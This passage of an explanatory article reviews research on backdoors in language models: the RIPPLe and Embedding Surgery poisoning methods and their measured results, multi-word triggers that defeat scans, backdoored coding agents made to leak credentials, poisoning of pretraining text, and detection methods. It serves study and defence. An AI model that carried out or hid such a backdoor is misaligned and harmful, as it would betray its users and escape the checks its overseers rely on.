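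Kurita and colleagues made this more precise with two losses, which are measures of error. The poisoning loss, L_P, is low when texts with the trigger land in the attacker's class. The fine-tuning loss, L_FT, is low when the model does the user's task well. The gradient of a loss, written ∇L, is the direction in which changing the weights increases that loss fastest. Each fine-tuning step moves the weights a short distance against the gradient of L_FT. If η is the learning rate, one step changes the poisoning loss by approximately

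ΔL_P ≈ −η (∇L_P · ∇L_FT)

The term in brackets is the inner product of the two gradients. If it is positive, the gradients point in broadly the same direction, and the user's own training strengthens the backdoor. Training weakens the backdoor if the inner product is negative, because the two goals conflict, and leaves it roughly unchanged if the inner product is zero. As a hypothetical example, a learning rate of 0.01 and an inner product of −2 would raise the poisoning loss by 0.02 in one step.

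Kurita and colleagues' method, RIPPLe (Restricted Inner Product Poison Learning), adds a penalty whenever the inner product of the poisoning and fine-tuning gradients is negative. This steers the attacker towards weights for which the backdoor and the user's fine-tuning do not conflict. An attacker without the user's data can estimate the fine-tuning gradient from similar data. Embedding Surgery initializes rare trigger words with an embedding already associated with the attacker's class. The researchers called the combination RIPPLES.

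The formula describes a single small step, but fine-tuning takes many, and the gradients change along the way. The approximation also gets worse as the steps get larger. The penalty therefore makes the backdoor more likely to survive fine-tuning but can't guarantee it.

### How well did it work?

The researchers measured success by the label flip rate, which is the share of texts from outside the attacker's target class that the model put in that class after the trigger was added. The table gives the results for RIPPLES on BERT with the usual fine-tuning settings. Performance on clean text is accuracy for film reviews and F1 for the other two tasks.

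| Task | Attacker's data | Label flip rate | Clean text, poisoned model | Clean text, unpoisoned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | User's own | 100% | 92.3 | 92.9 |
| Film reviews | Similar (three datasets) | 100% | 92.2–92.4 | 92.9 |
| Toxicity | User's own | 100% | 79.3 | 80.2 |
| Toxicity | Similar (two datasets) | 96.7–100% | 80.7–80.9 | 80.2 |
| Spam | User's own | 57.8% | 98.8 | 99.0 |
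| Spam | Similar (one dataset) | 60.5% | 68.8 | 99.0 |

The 60.5% result for spam came with a 30-point drop in F1 on clean email, so a user would probably have noticed a problem. The 57.8% result is more worrying because the filter otherwise worked almost perfectly.

Kurita and colleagues suggested, but did not test, that spam detection is hard to attack because spam has such obvious signs, like repeated mentions of get-rich-quick schemes. The emails were also much longer than the film reviews, but the researchers added trigger words roughly in proportion to length, so dilution alone is unlikely to explain the difference.

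They also used the names of five technology companies as triggers. The model then classified every negative film review containing a trigger as positive, while its accuracy on clean text stayed at 92%. A company could use such a backdoor to make software rate comments about it more favourably.

A simpler attack, which trains the model on poisoned examples, also reached a 100% flip rate in three of the four film-review tests. In those cases, the backdoor survived ordinary fine-tuning without any special method. RIPPLES helped in the fourth test, raising the flip rate from 14.5% to 100% and accuracy from 83.1% to 92.2%. It also helped on toxicity detection when the attacker had only similar data.

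### Does the headline claim hold?

Kurita and colleagues concluded that RIPPLES could achieve success rates "as high as 100%" without access to the user's data or fine-tuning settings. Their results support the claim about data, at least for film reviews and toxicity. The evidence on settings is weaker, because the 100% results in the table came from fine-tuning with the same learning rate and batch size (the number of examples per step) that the attacker had used.

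With the user's own data, the flip rate on film reviews stayed at 100% when the researchers switched to another training algorithm, but fell to between 50.0% and 63.1% when they combined a higher learning rate with smaller batches. On XLNet, a second pretrained model, the same combination cut the rate from at least 99% to between 28.3% and 40.2%. An unpoisoned XLNet already misclassified 12.9% of these reviews, so the backdoor added less than 30 percentage points. The main text's claim that RIPPLES kept a flip rate of at least 50% "in all cases" is true of BERT but not of XLNet, whose results are in the appendix.

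Rates for toxicity stayed higher, at 81.7% to 100%. When the attacker had neither the user's data nor matching settings, the highest rate on any task was 91.3%, and the rates for film reviews were only 50% to 56%. The claim is defensible because it says "as high as", but 100% is the best case.

It is also unclear how much the gradient penalty contributed. Under the changed settings, with only similar data, RIPPLe without Embedding Surgery did worse than the simple attack on two of the three film-review tests. Adding Embedding Surgery to the simple attack gave 29.0%, 37.6% and 57.2%, compared with 52.8%, 50.0% and 55.8% for RIPPLES, which combines RIPPLe with Embedding Surgery. RIPPLES was higher in two of the three cases, but much of the resilience seems to have come from the starting point that Embedding Surgery provides.

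### The defences proposed in 2020

One defence is to compare a file's checksum, a short code computed from its contents, with the one the original publisher gives. If the two differ, the file has changed. A match shows only that the file is the one the publisher released, so this check catches tampered copies but doesn't help if the publisher is the attacker.

The second defence is to look for the triggers. Kurita and colleagues added each word in the vocabulary to sample texts, measured its flip rate and compared that with how common the word was. In the film-review and toxicity models, the triggers stood out as rare words with unusually high flip rates. They were harder to spot in the spam model, where the backdoor was weaker but still let through more than half of the spam.

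Davison, who led a discussion of the paper on the forum of Hugging Face, a model-sharing site, asked whether people should run such a scan before they deploy a model they did not train. Scanning for single words is feasible because BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 entries, but scanning for pairs of words would require about 450 million tests. Kurita and colleagues expected multi-word triggers to need better defences.

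They also noted that a high learning rate can be a countermeasure. But it lowers accuracy (an unpoisoned BERT fell from 92.9% to 90.9% on film reviews), and at least half of the attacks on BERT still worked.

Li, Song and colleagues (2021) soon introduced a stronger attack in *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning*. They observed that fine-tuning mostly changes a model's last layers, so they put the backdoor in the first ones. With a high learning rate, their flip rate on short film reviews was 51% to 57%, compared with 16% to 18% for RIPPLe. The comparison favors their method because they tested RIPPLe without Embedding Surgery. They also trained the model to respond to two words together and ignore either word alone, which defeats a scan of single words. This reduced the flip rate to between 42% and 55%.

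### Do backdoors survive in large language models?

People still build on weights that others trained, and now they use them for more than classifiers. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Cursor, which built its coding model Composer 2 from another developer's model, Kimi K2.5. The paper studies coding agents. Because these agents edit files and run commands, a backdoor can cause harmful actions as well as wrong labels. The backdoor in the study made the agent send secret credentials to the attacker.

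The backdoor worked in all 100 test cases on each of three models before clean fine-tuning, which cut the success rates to 8%, 20% and 7%. The researchers then trained the models further with reinforcement learning, which rewards an agent for completing tasks, and the rates barely changed (7%, 20% and 8%). Fine-tuning weakened the backdoor more than in most of the 2020 experiments but did not remove it.

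Zhan and colleagues linked a backdoor's survival through fine-tuning to its initial strength and to how well its gradient agrees with that of clean training. RIPPLe measures this agreement with the inner product of the two gradients. When Zhan and colleagues increased both strength and agreement before release, the backdoor's success rate after fine-tuning rose from 20% to 74% on one model. It rose less on the other two, to 21% and 37%.

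However, the largest model solved far fewer software problems after the researchers inserted the backdoor. Its success rate fell from 33.7% to 6.7%, and training on clean data did not restore it. A user who compared the model with the original would see the difference. The two smaller models had solved none of the problems even before the backdoor was inserted, so their results provide little evidence about this loss of performance. Kurita and colleagues had required a poisoned model to perform like a clean one, and these experiments do not show that a capable agent can meet that condition.

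*Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes backdoors that stay inactive in the published model until the user fine-tunes it. Testing the download before fine-tuning would miss such a backdoor, so the user also needs to test the fine-tuned model.

### Poisoning the training text

The 2020 attack depended on persuading people to download altered weights. An attacker can also plant text on the web and wait for a developer to collect it as training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute tested this in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) and mixed the training data with documents that taught the models to produce gibberish after a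 trigger.

About 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in every size of model tested, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The attack failed with 100 documents. A checksum doesn't protect against this attack, because the model is already poisoned when the honest developer releases it.

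Souly and colleagues' backdoor made the model produce gibberish, which is a mild harm, and they did not test whether the backdoor survives the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch languages.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) partly fills that gap. The researchers poisoned 0.1% of the pretraining text, then trained the models on clean data in several stages. Backdoors from one design of poisoned text survived in models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, while another design produced a much weaker backdoor. The researchers measured success generously, based on 32 attempts per prompt, so the backdoor may fail on most individual attempts.

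### Can a defender find the backdoor?

The word scan of 2020 relied on the trigger being a single rare word and on the defender knowing which labels to watch. Neither is a safe assumption for a model that writes free text. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that needs no prior knowledge of the trigger or the harmful behaviour. It exploits three tendencies of poisoned models:

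- They memorise their poisoning data and can be prompted to reproduce parts of it, including the trigger.
- Their attention fixes on the trigger almost regardless of the rest of the prompt, and their output becomes far less varied.
- They often respond to incomplete versions of the trigger, so the scanner does not have to find the exact wording.

Microsoft tested the scanner on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters and reports that it was effective and raised few false alarms. It works best when the trigger always produces the same output. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most but not all of six models with backdoors that produce insecure code, which varies from case to case. The scanner also requires access to the weights, so customers can't use it on a closed commercial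 model. An attacker can also train a model to ignore incomplete triggers, as Li and colleagues did in 2021.

Some triggers have no fixed wording. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) built a backdoor that responds to obsessive enthusiasm for a series of novels but not to a mere mention of it. They found only weak signs of the memorisation that Microsoft's scanner depends on. Their method trains a second, clean model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts. The imitation should fail where the suspect model does something unusual, so the defender examines the prompts on which the two models differ most.

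They ranked 518 groups of prompts this way and scored each ranking from 0 to 1, with 1 for a perfect order. For four backdoors they had built, the better of two versions of the method scored between 0.63 and 0.78, while random orders averaged 0.18 to 0.31. On an existing model with a fixed trigger phrase, it scored only 0.40, still above the random average of 0.17. The researchers had deliberately included a few groups of prompts on topics close to the triggers. They argue that any large collection would contain such prompts, but a defender with a narrower collection could miss the backdoor.

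Other methods examine the weights without running the model. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, tested adapters, which are small add-on files that modify a model. Their detector separated poisoned from clean adapters with 100% accuracy, but they had trained it on labelled examples of both, which a defender facing a new kind of attack would not have. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, recovered part of a trigger phrase from the weights without such examples. But the method failed on all 16 models when Khilar simulated an attacker who knew about it.

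The most extensive public assessment, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), gives less reason for optimism about large models. It reports on a multi-year programme of IARPA, the US intelligence services' research agency. Weight analysis worked best on small models and was much less effective on large ones. Reconstructing the trigger was arguably the most successful approach, but it takes a lot of computing power. Reese and colleagues call large language models an unsolved security problem because there are so many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation.

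They also found that clean models can develop similar weaknesses by learning false shortcuts from their data, so an odd response to a word doesn't prove sabotage. The removal methods they tested reduced the threat but could not guarantee that the model was clean. A user who finds a backdoor in a downloaded model is therefore safer replacing the model than trying to repair it.
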